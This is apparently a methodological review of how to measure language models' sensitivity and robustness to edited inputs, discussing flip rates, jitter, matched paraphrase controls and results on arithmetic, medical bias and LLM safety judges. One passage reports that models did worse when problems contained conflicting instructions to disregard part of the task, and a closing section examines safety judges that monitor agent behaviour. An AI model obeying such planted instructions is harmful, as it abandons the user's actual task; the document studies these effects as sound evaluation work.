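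Both findings can be true, because a model may give the new correct answer much more probability than before while still ranking some other number first. Its RCC is then large, but its answers are no better. The formula also contributes to the ratios, because it nearly cancels small changes in the direct effect but not in the total effect. The flip rate is the better guide to whether these models could do the arithmetic, and it indicates they mostly could not.

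GPT-3 Davinci showed the opposite pattern, with the highest direct effect of all the models by RCC but a low one by flip rate. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the model kept giving the same answer with varying confidence. For example, if the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and no other number exceeds 0.3, the RCC is 0.67 but the answer doesn't change.

Davinci-003 did much better than the earlier models when measured by flip rate. On problems with two numbers, its total effect was 0.84 higher than its direct effect of 0.17. The total effect must therefore have been almost exactly 1, since the two figures sum to slightly more than 1 only because of rounding. When the template changed instead of the numbers, the gap was 0.76.

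This didn't hold for problems with three numbers, where Davinci-003's direct effect rose to 0.87, meaning that it changed its answer 87% of the time even though the correct answer stayed the same. Since a flip rate can't exceed 1, the gap between its total and direct effects was at most 13 percentage points.

A model can also have a larger gap and still be less sensitive. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, had a gap of 9.5 points, compared with 9.0 for the original model, but both of its effects were lower. It had become more robust by changing its answers less often, including when it should have changed them.

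As a check, Stolfo and colleagues removed the question from each problem, so the text no longer specified what to calculate. The total and direct effects became about equal, as they should for a model that is guessing. This makes it unlikely that the gaps came from a pattern in the templates.

### Arithmetic tests in 2026

Current models can solve most problems of this kind. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports that frontier models score above 95% on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps. Models that write out their reasoning also have an advantage that the models in the older study lacked.

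Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, edited GSM8K problems in both directions. They either changed one number, usually by 1 or 2, or paraphrased the problem and kept every number. They tested three versions of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and used only problems that the model in question could already solve without written reasoning. These are the results in English:

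| Model | Reasoning | Old answer after a new number | Correct answer after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No | 31% | 70% |
| 7B | Yes | 25% | 100% |
| 14B | No | 27% | 86% |
| 14B | Yes | 16% | 100% |
| 32B | No | 32% | 81% |
| 32B | Yes | 20% | 99% |

Unlike Alpaca's training, written reasoning improved both sensitivity and robustness. However, each model had ten attempts per problem, and one matching attempt was enough to count as giving an answer. A model that gave the new answer nine times and the old answer once would still count as giving the old answer. The third column therefore understates the models' usual sensitivity, and the fourth overstates their usual robustness.

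Liu and colleagues also gave the edited problems to Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, with one attempt at each. It typically repeated its original answer on fewer than 10% of the problems with a new number, and often on more than 95% of the paraphrased problems. As flip rates, these are a total effect above 0.9 and a direct effect often below 0.05. For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the two effects were nearly equal. These figures may understate Gemini's sensitivity, because changing a number doesn't always change the correct answer. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 10% of their number edits left the correct answer unchanged, but they based this estimate on Gemini's own answers, so it may include some of Gemini's mistakes.

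Some open-weight models still have more trouble with long problems than with short ones. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in problems and recalculated the answers. They kept the new numbers small, which avoids the difficulty that Długosz and colleagues found in GSM-Symbolic. DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B mostly stayed near or above 98% on MAWPS, one of the three collections in Stolfo and colleagues' study, but lost 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, where the problems are longer. Some of that loss may not be due to the new numbers, because the test used problems that a model had already answered correctly. A model that was right by luck the first time could fail on a second attempt even if the problem were unchanged.

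A label-changing edit can also make a problem impossible to solve, in which case the correct response is to say so. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, on such edits and on six kinds that preserve the answer. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and new formatting well. All four reliably recognised when essential information was missing, but they often calculated an answer to a problem with an impossible premise. They also did much worse when the text included instructions that conflicted with the task, such as an instruction to disregard part of the problem.

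With more recent models, it can be harder to decide what the correct response is than to measure the change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much. Alex therefore weighs 498 pounds, and together they weigh 623. The edit adds a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds. In ten attempts per model, the flip rate, here the share of answers that changed to 622, was 0.9 for GPT-5.5, 1.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.7. All three identified the contradiction, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually accepted the recorded weight, while Claude usually relied on the calculation. Whether a high flip rate is good here depends on which weight we consider correct.

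## Separating the feature from the wording that carries it

An edit to a text never changes only the feature being tested. Changing a patient's gender in a medical question requires replacing words, and a classifier may respond to the new words regardless of their meaning. Rozanova and colleagues guarded against this by pairing each set of label-changing edits with a set of label-preserving edits of the same kind. Tests for bias lack this pairing because swapping the patient's gender should usually leave the answer the same. The tester therefore gets a single flip rate and needs something to compare it with.

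### One value, many wordings

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with treatments that come in several versions. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery, where the outcome may depend on the surgeon. Let Y(a, k) be a patient's outcome under version k of treatment a. The version makes no difference if

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every patient and any two versions k and k′

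This condition is called "treatment variation irrelevance". When it fails, "the effect of surgery" has no single value. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) therefore recommends that researchers working with observational data compare well-defined treatments that match the versions in the data.

We can still define an average effect. Let K(a) be the version that a patient would receive under treatment a. Then the overall effect of a compared with a* is

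E[Y(a, K(a))] − E[Y(a*, K(a*))]

This is the relevant quantity for a patient who must decide whether to have surgery but can't choose the surgeon. It changes if the mix of surgeons changes.

Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to text. An edit replaces specific words, but a medical note can express gender through "28F", "a 28-year-old woman", a first name or a string of pronouns. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of male patients urgent. Changing "M" to "F" in their notes lowers the share to 58%, while changing "man" to "woman" along with every pronoun lowers it to 52%. The effect of gender is −0.02 with the first wording and −0.08 with the second. The average effect in a hospital depends on how often it uses each style, and is −0.05 if it uses both equally.

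Pearl disputes that versions of a treatment cause a problem for the theory. He argues in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that the rule linking hypothetical outcomes to observed ones is a theorem and needs no change even when versions have side effects. Even if Pearl is right about the logic, a tester still has to find out how much of a classifier's response is due to the wording.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, show that the measured effect of a patient's gender can depend on whether the edit also changes the patient's name. They built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from hospital records, with a different gender and first name in each version, and asked five language models to rate the urgency of each case from 1 to 5. The rating changed in between 9.9% and 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. The female version received the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often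 as the male version with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.34 times as often with Gemini-3-Flash. When Young and Matthews changed the gender but kept the name, the ratio fell to 1.57 for DeepSeek and to 1.00, or no bias in either direction, for Gemini.

Testers can deal with a compound treatment by splitting the edit into parts. They can also word the same edit in several ways and see whether the effect persists, or compare the edit with a control that leaves the feature unchanged.

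### Running the identical input again

The simplest control is to run the model twice on the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answer can change between runs, and the rate at which it does is the model's jitter. For Gemini-3-Flash, Young and Matthews measured a jitter of 0.4%, compared with a flip rate of 11.7% under the gender and name swap, so random variation explains very little of the flip rate. When they removed the name, age and gender from the prompt, the flip rate fell to 0.5%. If the two versions differed only in these details, removing them made the versions identical, and the 0.5% is a second measurement of jitter.

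Jitter also affects averages. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) has language models answer questionnaires in the role of people with given profiles, then changes one field of the profile, such as education. It measures the effect as the absolute value of the average change in a score, divided by the standard deviation of the changes. With 100 profiles, repeated runs of unchanged profiles give an effect of about 0.09. Theory predicts about 0.08, because the average of 100 independent changes has a standard error of a tenth of their standard deviation, and 0.08 is roughly the expected absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and that spread. An effect of 0.1 is therefore no evidence that the model responded to the edit.

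But a model with no jitter can still be sensitive to wording. A trained BERT classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so even one flip exceeds its jitter. We then know that the edit caused the flip, but not whether the change in the feature or the change in wording did.

### Paraphrases of the same size

To separate the feature from its wording, Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. They first tried this on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, excluding those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They swapped all the gendered words in one version of each question and paraphrased a randomly chosen sentence in another. The two models they tested had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

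| Model size | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | Excess | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.04 |

The p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce an excess at least this large. For the smaller model, the gender swap changed about 137 answers (14.9%), but harmless rewording changed about 130, so the flip rate alone is weak evidence of serious gender bias. The larger model changes its answers half as often, but it has the larger excess and the better evidence of a response to gender.

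The paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with, because larger rewordings flip the model's answer more often. Yang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 100 patient descriptions at five levels, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). They then asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home and whether each should visit a clinic. As the paraphrases changed more tokens, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on the first question and from 5% to 13% on the second. If we compared a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that changes 40%, we could easily miss a real effect of gender.

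They therefore match the sizes for each text. A program counts the tokens that the targeted edit changes, and a language model gets up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase whose share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of the edit's. If every attempt fails, they normally keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the edit's share. In one message, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens, and the matched paraphrase changes "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

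The number of changed tokens is still only a rough guide to how much an edit should matter. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, had an annotator rate 192 edits from 0 to 3 by how strongly they should shift the answer to a question. Half were edits to the question and half to a model's written reasoning. They then compared the ratings with three automatic measures:

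| Measure | Correlation, edits to the question | Correlation, edits to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between numerical representations of the two texts | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Change in how predictable the text is | 0.07 | −0.28 |
| Rating by a language model given the same guidelines | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The distance between two texts is almost useless for predicting whether the answer should change. A paraphrase control should match the targeted edit in surface size but have a strength of 0, and a language model could check the strength before the test. The same check would help with edits that are meant to change the answer. Le and colleagues rated an existing collection of altered reasoning steps and found that more than half had a strength of 0 or 1, so keeping the same answer after one of these weak edits was usually not an error.

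### What survived on MedPerturb

The main test of matched paraphrases is a reanalysis of MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset of patient descriptions. Its creators reported that changes in gender and style influence language models more than they do human experts. Yang and colleagues used 100 of the descriptions, some written by GPT-4 about cancer patients and others taken from an online forum where clinicians answer health questions. Two versions of Llama 3.1 answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether they could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as laboratory tests.

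Of the four kinds of edit, two swapped or removed the patient's gender, one added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", and one added colourful language such as exclamations and "really". The four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change made 120 tests. Yang and colleagues ran the tests in groups of twelve, so they required a p-value below about 0.004 instead of the usual 0.05 to limit false positives.

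Only five of the 120 tests found a larger response to the edit than to the matched paraphrase. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit produced a significant effect on any question, with either model, on any measure.

They also tried a simpler control, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to the start of the original text. Here are the excess flip rates under both controls for the question about managing at home, in percentage points:

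| Edit | 8B, against paraphrase | 8B, against added sentence | 70B, against paraphrase | 70B, against added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap gender | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove gender | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add hedges | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Add colourful language | 17 | 26 | 2 | 10 |

When the control is one short added sentence, both models respond to hedges and colourful language. But the edits that target these features are much larger than that control, typically changing more than half as many tokens as the original text contains. When the control is instead a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text, the effect of hedges disappears for both models, and most of the effect of colourful language disappears for the larger one.

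Even the five surviving results may be somewhat inflated, because some colourful edits were so long that no paraphrase could match them. In the sneezing example, the edit changed 222 tokens and the best paraphrase changed only 142. A control that is too small makes the targeted edit look more powerful. Yang and colleagues doubt that this mismatch explains the whole effect, since half of the paraphrases for the colourful edits reached at least 97% of their target. The gender results don't have this problem, because 98% of their controls were within the half-point tolerance.

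In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues used jitter as the control. They collected ten answers to each original text and ten to each edited one, with the models' usual randomness switched on. Suppose the original gets nine "yes" answers and the edited text gets six. If the edit had no effect, all twenty answers would come from the same distribution, and dividing them at random into two groups of ten would often produce a similar difference. They repeated this division 10,000 times for the whole dataset and checked how often the average difference was as large as the observed one.

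By this standard, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect. They included every combination with hedges or colourful language, and the gender swap on two questions with the larger model. A tester who controlled only for jitter would have counted all 14 as responses to the feature, but 12 of them showed no significant effect when the control was a matched paraphrase.

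But the two analyses differ in more than the control. The jitter test uses sampled answers and checks whether the edited text changes them at all, while the paraphrase test uses other measures and requires the edit to have a larger effect than the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues don't try to determine how many of the twelve disappeared because of this stricter requirement.

### Checking the test itself

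A test that rejects nearly everything may be unable to detect anything. Yang and colleagues checked this by asking "Is this patient male?", a question whose answer must depend on gender. Swapping the gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. These rates were 84 and 96 points higher than those for the matched paraphrase, and all five measures were significant.

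They also needed an edit that should have no effect, so they raised the patient's age by one year, for example from 28 to 29, and kept the question about whether the patient is male. The smaller model's flip rate was two points lower than under the paraphrase, and the larger model's was the same. For the smaller model, one of the five measures was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

These checks cover only the extremes. A test that detects a 96-point effect could still miss a five-point one. The experiment on biographies of professors and nurses is better evidence that the method can detect small effects, because it found a gender effect there even though the swap added less than one point to the flip rate. But that experiment used 4,472 texts, and MedPerturb has 100.

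### Random substitutions of equal length

Another control edits the same part of the text as the targeted edit but inserts random words. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested eleven language models on decisions in ten fields, such as hiring, lending and investment. They changed a person's name, the credentials of a source ("JP Morgan's top-rated sector analyst" became "a retail investor blog"), or the framing of a fact (95% survived or 5% died). For each case, they also made 20 control versions by substituting random words of equal token length in the same part of the text.

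Replacing the same words with random ones matches the location of the edit as well as its size, which a paraphrase may not. But random words can turn a sensible sentence into nonsense, and a model may respond differently to nonsense than to harmless rewording.

To compare the swap with the controls, they define a win rate. Let dᵢ be 1 if the targeted swap changes the answer in case i and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵢ be the share of the 20 control versions that change it. With N cases,

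win rate = (number of cases with dᵢ > cᵢ) / N

They treat a win rate above 55% as confirmation that the model responds to the targeted feature. But under this formula, the win rate can never exceed the flip rate. If the swap doesn't change the answer, dᵢ is 0, which can't be greater than a share, so only cases that flipped can count as wins.

Pooled over the eleven models, the highest flip rate in any field was 22.6%, for changes of credentials in investment decisions. Even if no random substitution had changed an answer, the win rate there would have been 22.6%, so no pooled result in the study could have reached the 55% threshold.

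The threshold makes more sense in the method from which Basu and Chakraborty adapted the test. *ICE* (2026) scores an explanation by how well the words it cites preserve a model's prediction. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets of words that score lower. An explanation no better than a random choice of words would win about half the time, so 55% is slightly better than chance.

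Flips need a different formula because they produce many ties. One repair is to compare the swap with each control version separately and count a tie as half a win. If F is the flip rate under the swap and C the average flip rate under the controls, then

win rate = ½ + ½ × (F − C)

A win rate of 50% now means no difference, and 55% means an excess flip rate of ten percentage points. If random substitutions changed 5% of the investment decisions, the win rate for credentials would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.226 − 0.05), or about 59%.

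Basu and Chakraborty's flip rates don't depend on the win rate. For flip rates, they use a noise level of 5%, which they estimated from 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. Of the 30 combinations of field and edit, only three have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 5%: credentials in investment, credentials in hiring, and framing in investment.

But the 5% threshold can't be right for every model and field. Changing a name altered only 2.2% of answers on average, though a name presumably matters at least as much as a comma. Three of the models changed fewer than 1.5% of their answers across all the edits. For a model that stable, a flip rate of 4% could be a real effect, which a 5% threshold would hide. The control should come from the same model and texts as the edit.

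### Is the paraphrase test too strict?

The matched paraphrase has the opposite weakness if it changes the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache is arguably worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might take it more seriously. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a patient's description is certain to preserve its meaning. If some paraphrases change the meaning enough to justify a different answer, the control's flip rate is too high and the test can miss a real effect of gender.

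They therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from the paraphrase, not as proof that the feature has no effect. With only 100 texts, a null result is weak evidence of no effect.

The test can also miss a bias because it ignores the direction of an effect. Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people with different demographic profiles. With the larger Llama model, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures.

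Suppose changing the race raises the log-odds by 1 in every decision, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 in half the decisions and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The changes are equally large, so a test that compares only their size finds little or no difference. But the average signed shift is 1 for race and 0 for the paraphrase, and most people would call the race effect a bias. Comparing signed averages would have been more informative for DiscrimEval.

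Such a comparison still needs a control, because harmless edits can also shift the output in a consistent direction. An earlier study had found racial bias in GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, using Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the study, five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference in the average probability of refusing treatment. Matched paraphrases produced a significant difference in 18 of 28 comparisons.

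A follow-up compared the signed shifts directly. Changing a patient from white to Asian significantly lowered GPT-2's log-odds of giving treatment, by 0.087, relative to an added sentence. The drop relative to a matched paraphrase was only 0.004 and was not significant.

A more basic objection to subtracting a control is that it can discount unfair decisions. Young and Matthews adopt a definition on which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. By this definition, if a gender swap changes a patient's diagnosis, the decision is unfair to that patient, even if a paraphrase would have changed it too.

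The raw flip rate measures how many decisions would change under this particular edit, while the excess flip rate measures how much of that change we can attribute to gender. If paraphrases cause nearly as many flips as gender swaps do, training the model to ignore gendered words would leave most of the instability in place.

### Wording the same edit differently

A real effect of a feature should persist when the tester words the edit differently. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) checked this on a large scale in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They had a language model search for unexpected behaviour in other models and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

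They use these experiments to collect claims that a given edit substantially changes how often a behaviour occurs. They count a claim as true if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by no more than 15. They describe each edit by its intention, such as "change the athlete to a musician", not its exact words. A second language model then makes the edit afresh, and they keep the claim only if the result is the same. This removes effects that depend on incidental wording, such as a story's heroine becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial change to the prompt.

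They also discard claims based on edits that changed more than one thing. Some of those edits tested several factors on purpose, and others altered something by accident in a long text. About 90% of claims pass each check, and about 80% pass both:

| Model | Source of prompts | Claims before the checks | Same result with new wording | Also changed only one thing | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
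| Gemma-3-27B | User conversations | 1,637 | 1,433 | 1,294 | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | User conversations | 1,870 | 1,666 | 1,497 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User conversations | 1,309 | 1,173 | 1,076 | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | Simulated safety audits | 1,442 | 1,277 | 1,196 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Simulated safety audits | 708 | 630 | 580 | 82% |

This is a much higher survival rate than on MedPerturb, where the paraphrase control eliminated 12 of 14 effects, but the two figures measure different things. Half of the claims before the checks were false, meaning that the edit had little effect, so the 80% isn't purely a survival rate for effects. Karvonen and colleagues had also already removed claims with vague explanations, and their true claims all involve shifts of at least 50 points. Incidental changes in wording can more easily produce a difference of one or two points, like the one between the gender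 swaps and the paraphrases on MedQA.

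## Reading sensitivity and robustness together

Suppose we test four binary classifiers on the same label-changing and label-preserving edits. One is always right, one gives every input the same label, one labels each input by coin toss, and one is always wrong.

| Classifier | TCE | DCE | TCE − DCE | Moves from the old correct label to the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
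| Same answer every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 25% |
| Always wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The constant classifier matches the perfect one on the direct effect, and the coin flip has a total effect of 0.5 because two tosses differ half the time. Using both rates distinguishes these two classifiers from the perfect one, but the classifier that is always wrong still matches it on both. With only two labels, a classifier that is wrong about both versions of a text changes its answer whenever the correct label changes. This can happen in practice, for example if a program reads a model's two outputs in the wrong order. The tester should therefore record which label the prediction changed from and to, as in the last column.

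Training a model to improve one of the rates can make the other worse. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT on NLI examples with random synonym substitutions to teach it to ignore them. Afterwards, a search for synonym swaps that changed the model's answer succeeded on 11% of examples, down from 36%. But a search for a single antonym that left its answer unchanged succeeded on 63%, up from 56%. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the antonym figure rose from 56% to 67%. A test of robustness alone would have shown only the improvement. Some antonyms don't change the correct label, so the antonym figures are probably too high both before and after the training. Training BERT on both kinds of edit avoided the trade-off, and both searches then succeeded less often than after ordinary training.

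A low total effect is a bad sign whatever the direct effect is. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge of whether answers to medical questions met a written criterion. When the criterion was reversed, the judge changed its verdict on only 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. Random verdicts would have changed about 50% of the time. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since an answer that names no dose fails both "recommends a low dose" and "recommends a high dose". But when the criterion stayed the same and an answer written to meet it was replaced with one written to violate it, the verdict still changed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs.

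### Ratio or difference

A single score can combine sensitivity and robustness and still separate a valid judge from one that never changes its verdict or one that always does. Both of these broken judges score 0 on TCE − DCE, and also on the smaller of sensitivity and robustness (counted as 1 − DCE). *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that no score that rises with both sensitivity and robustness can separate a valid judge from these two. Neither score rules out a judge that is always wrong, but neither does the paper's own definition of validity, which requires the verdict to change when the correct verdict does and ignores the direction of the change.

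The usual ways to combine the total causal effect (TCE) and the direct causal effect (DCE) are the difference, TCE − DCE, and the ratio, TCE / DCE. Rozanova and colleagues report both. For word-pair edits, the difference and the ratio rank their eight models in the same order. The lowest-ranked model has a total effect of 0.350 and a direct effect of 0.341, and the highest-ranked has 0.766 and 0.268, respectively. The rankings agree because the direct effect varies little between the models.

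The ratio becomes unstable when the direct effect is close to zero, and is undefined for a perfect classifier. Chen and colleagues' results show the problem. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. The label-changing edits either widened a claim, such as from one river basin to all basins, or made it firmer, such as by deleting "may". The label-preserving edits changed formatting, register or word order. Three annotators decided whether each edit had changed the correct verdict, which left 246 label-changing edits and 96 label-preserving ones.

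The judges gave numerical grades, which the researchers converted into verdicts with a cut-off. A cut-off that makes a judge change its verdict more readily raises both effects, so comparing judges at arbitrary cut-offs can put the worse one ahead. They therefore compared all seven at cut-offs where at least 90% of verdicts survived the label-preserving edits. These are the results for three of them:

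| Judge | TCE | DCE | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.561 | 0.083 | 6.7 | 0.478 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.245 | 0.094 | 2.6 | 0.151 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.168 | 0.021 | 8.1 | 0.147 |

GLM has a higher ratio than Claude, although it missed 83% of the changes that mattered and Claude missed 44%. GLM's direct effect of 0.021 comes from two changed verdicts out of 96. One more changed verdict would lower its ratio to 5.4, and one fewer would raise it to 16. Either would change the difference between its total and direct effects by only 0.01.

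The difference between the two rates is the better summary, but it also loses information. DeepSeek and GLM have almost the same difference, yet DeepSeek responds to more of the real changes and more of the irrelevant ones. The better choice depends on how serious each kind of error is, so the tester should report both rates alongside any summary.

On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They changed their verdict on 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that made it firmer.

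### What the difference leaves in

Researchers also compare the two effects to find out why a model changes its answer. Stolfo and colleagues suggest comparing the total effect of the template with the direct effect of the wording to get a sense of how much the operations matter, since the operations can't be changed on their own. Rozanova and colleagues apply the same reasoning to monotonicity. Subtracting the effect of the wording should leave the effect of the feature.

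But the subtraction works only if the wording changes in the same way in both sets of edits, and the changes will differ if certain words tend to accompany the feature. Suppose a classifier doesn't detect monotonicity itself, but treats every context with a negation word as downward monotone and every other context as upward monotone. It then combines this label correctly with the relation between the two terms. Suppose also that negation words occur in 80% of downward contexts and 10% of upward ones. If we use only word pairs in which one term is a kind of the other, the classifier changes its answer exactly when an edit adds or removes a negation word.

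A label-changing edit swaps an upward context for a downward one, or the reverse. Only one of the two contexts has a negation word with probability

TCE = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A label-preserving edit swaps two downward contexts or two upward ones. For downward contexts, the probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and for upward ones it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If half the edits are of each kind,

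DCE = ½ × (0.32 + 0.18) = 0.25

The classifier appears to have a fair grasp of monotonicity, with a difference of 0.49. More generally, if the word occurs in a share p of downward contexts and a share q of upward ones, then

TCE − DCE = [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The difference is therefore positive for any word more common in one kind of context than in the other. A positive difference is evidence that a classifier responds to monotonicity or to something that tends to accompany it, but we can't tell which from the difference alone.

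These invented figures are close to the best real ones in Rozanova and colleagues' study, 0.766 and 0.268. The real figures come from edits to the word pair, where a shortcut would need a different cue, such as length. In (brown sugar, sugar) and (tree, fruit tree), the more specific term is also the longer one, so a classifier could often guess the relation by counting words. We can't tell from the two rates whether the model does this.

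To expose the negation-word classifier, we need edits that separate the word from the feature:

| Edit to the context | Negation word | Correct answer | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have some …" → "All … study English" | Absent from both | Changes | Stays the same |
| "You can't live without …" → "I do not have any …" | Present in both | Changes | Stays the same |
| "I have some …" → "You can't live without …" | Appears | Stays the same | Changes |
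| "All … study English" → "I do not have any …" | Appears | Stays the same | Changes |

On these edits, the classifier has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1. The tester may not need new texts, because with the frequencies above, 26% of the label-changing edits and 25% of the label-preserving ones are already of this kind. The tester can sort the existing pairs by whether a negation word appears or disappears and report the rates separately. But the tester has to suspect the right cue. A classifier might instead rely on "any" or "yet", which are also typical of downward contexts, as in "There are no … yet".

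Even if no word tends to accompany the feature, the difference between the total and direct effects doesn't measure the strength of the right path. If a classifier responds to every change of label, but incidental wording also reverses its answer in 30% of edits, its direct effect is 0.3. Its total effect is 0.7, because the two reversals cancel out in 30% of the label-changing edits. The difference is only 0.4, even though the classifier responds to every change in the feature.

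### Judges that apply a safety policy

Some developers use language models to judge whether an AI agent's behaviour complied with a written safety policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested such judges by editing the policy while keeping the record of the agent's behaviour fixed. The records came from two public benchmarks, and the judges labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe".

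One set of edits preserved the policy's meaning. For a rule such as "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization", these edits changed the syntax, substituted synonyms, or moved the exception to the front. Three annotators checked six aspects of each rewrite, including the strength of the obligation, the exceptions and the default verdict. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that it preserved all six. About 97% passed on the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest until every rewrite passed.

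Another edit replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The strict policy told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one told it to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

They tested four small models that developers might use for this work, and one larger model, GPT-5.6-sol. In this table, excess flips are those above the judge's jitter:

| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exception moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
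|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the highest excess, but their results include 10.4% for Gemini when only the syntax changed. The figures for Gemini leave out replies that the program couldn't read. If each of those counted as a flip, Gemini's overall excess would be 26.6%. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips.

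Moving the exception had the largest effect on Claude and DeepSeek. These rewrites may not always be equivalent to the originals, even though the annotators approved them. In the paper's example, the new version states that sharing is acceptable once authorization has been verified, which the original rule only implies.

### Can the judges tell the two kinds of change apart?

In the table, switching from strict to lenient changed at least 32% of each judge's verdicts, while equivalent rewrites changed fewer than 9%, even with jitter included. The gap was at least 26 percentage points for every judge. All but one of the 516 strict-to-lenient flips went in the right direction, from "unsafe" to "safe". These results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the smaller judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" and "cannot distinguish" them.

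The claim fits smaller changes to the policy better. Weng and colleagues also weakened "must not" to "should avoid", and rewrote the policy to describe safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. These edits produced excess flips of −2.5% to 9.7%, about the same range as for the equivalent rewrites. But a slightly weaker policy should change only a few borderline verdicts, and the annotators found that 30% of these edits hadn't changed the meaning. Without knowing which verdicts should have changed, we can't tell whether the judges reacted too little.

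The strict-to-lenient results contain stronger evidence of a problem. They come from a benchmark in which each record has two human labels, one assigned under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. If the labels agree, switching to a lenient policy should leave the verdict the same. If they differ, the verdict should change. The flip rates for these two groups are therefore close to a direct and a total effect:

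| Judge | Flips where the human labels agree | Flips where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
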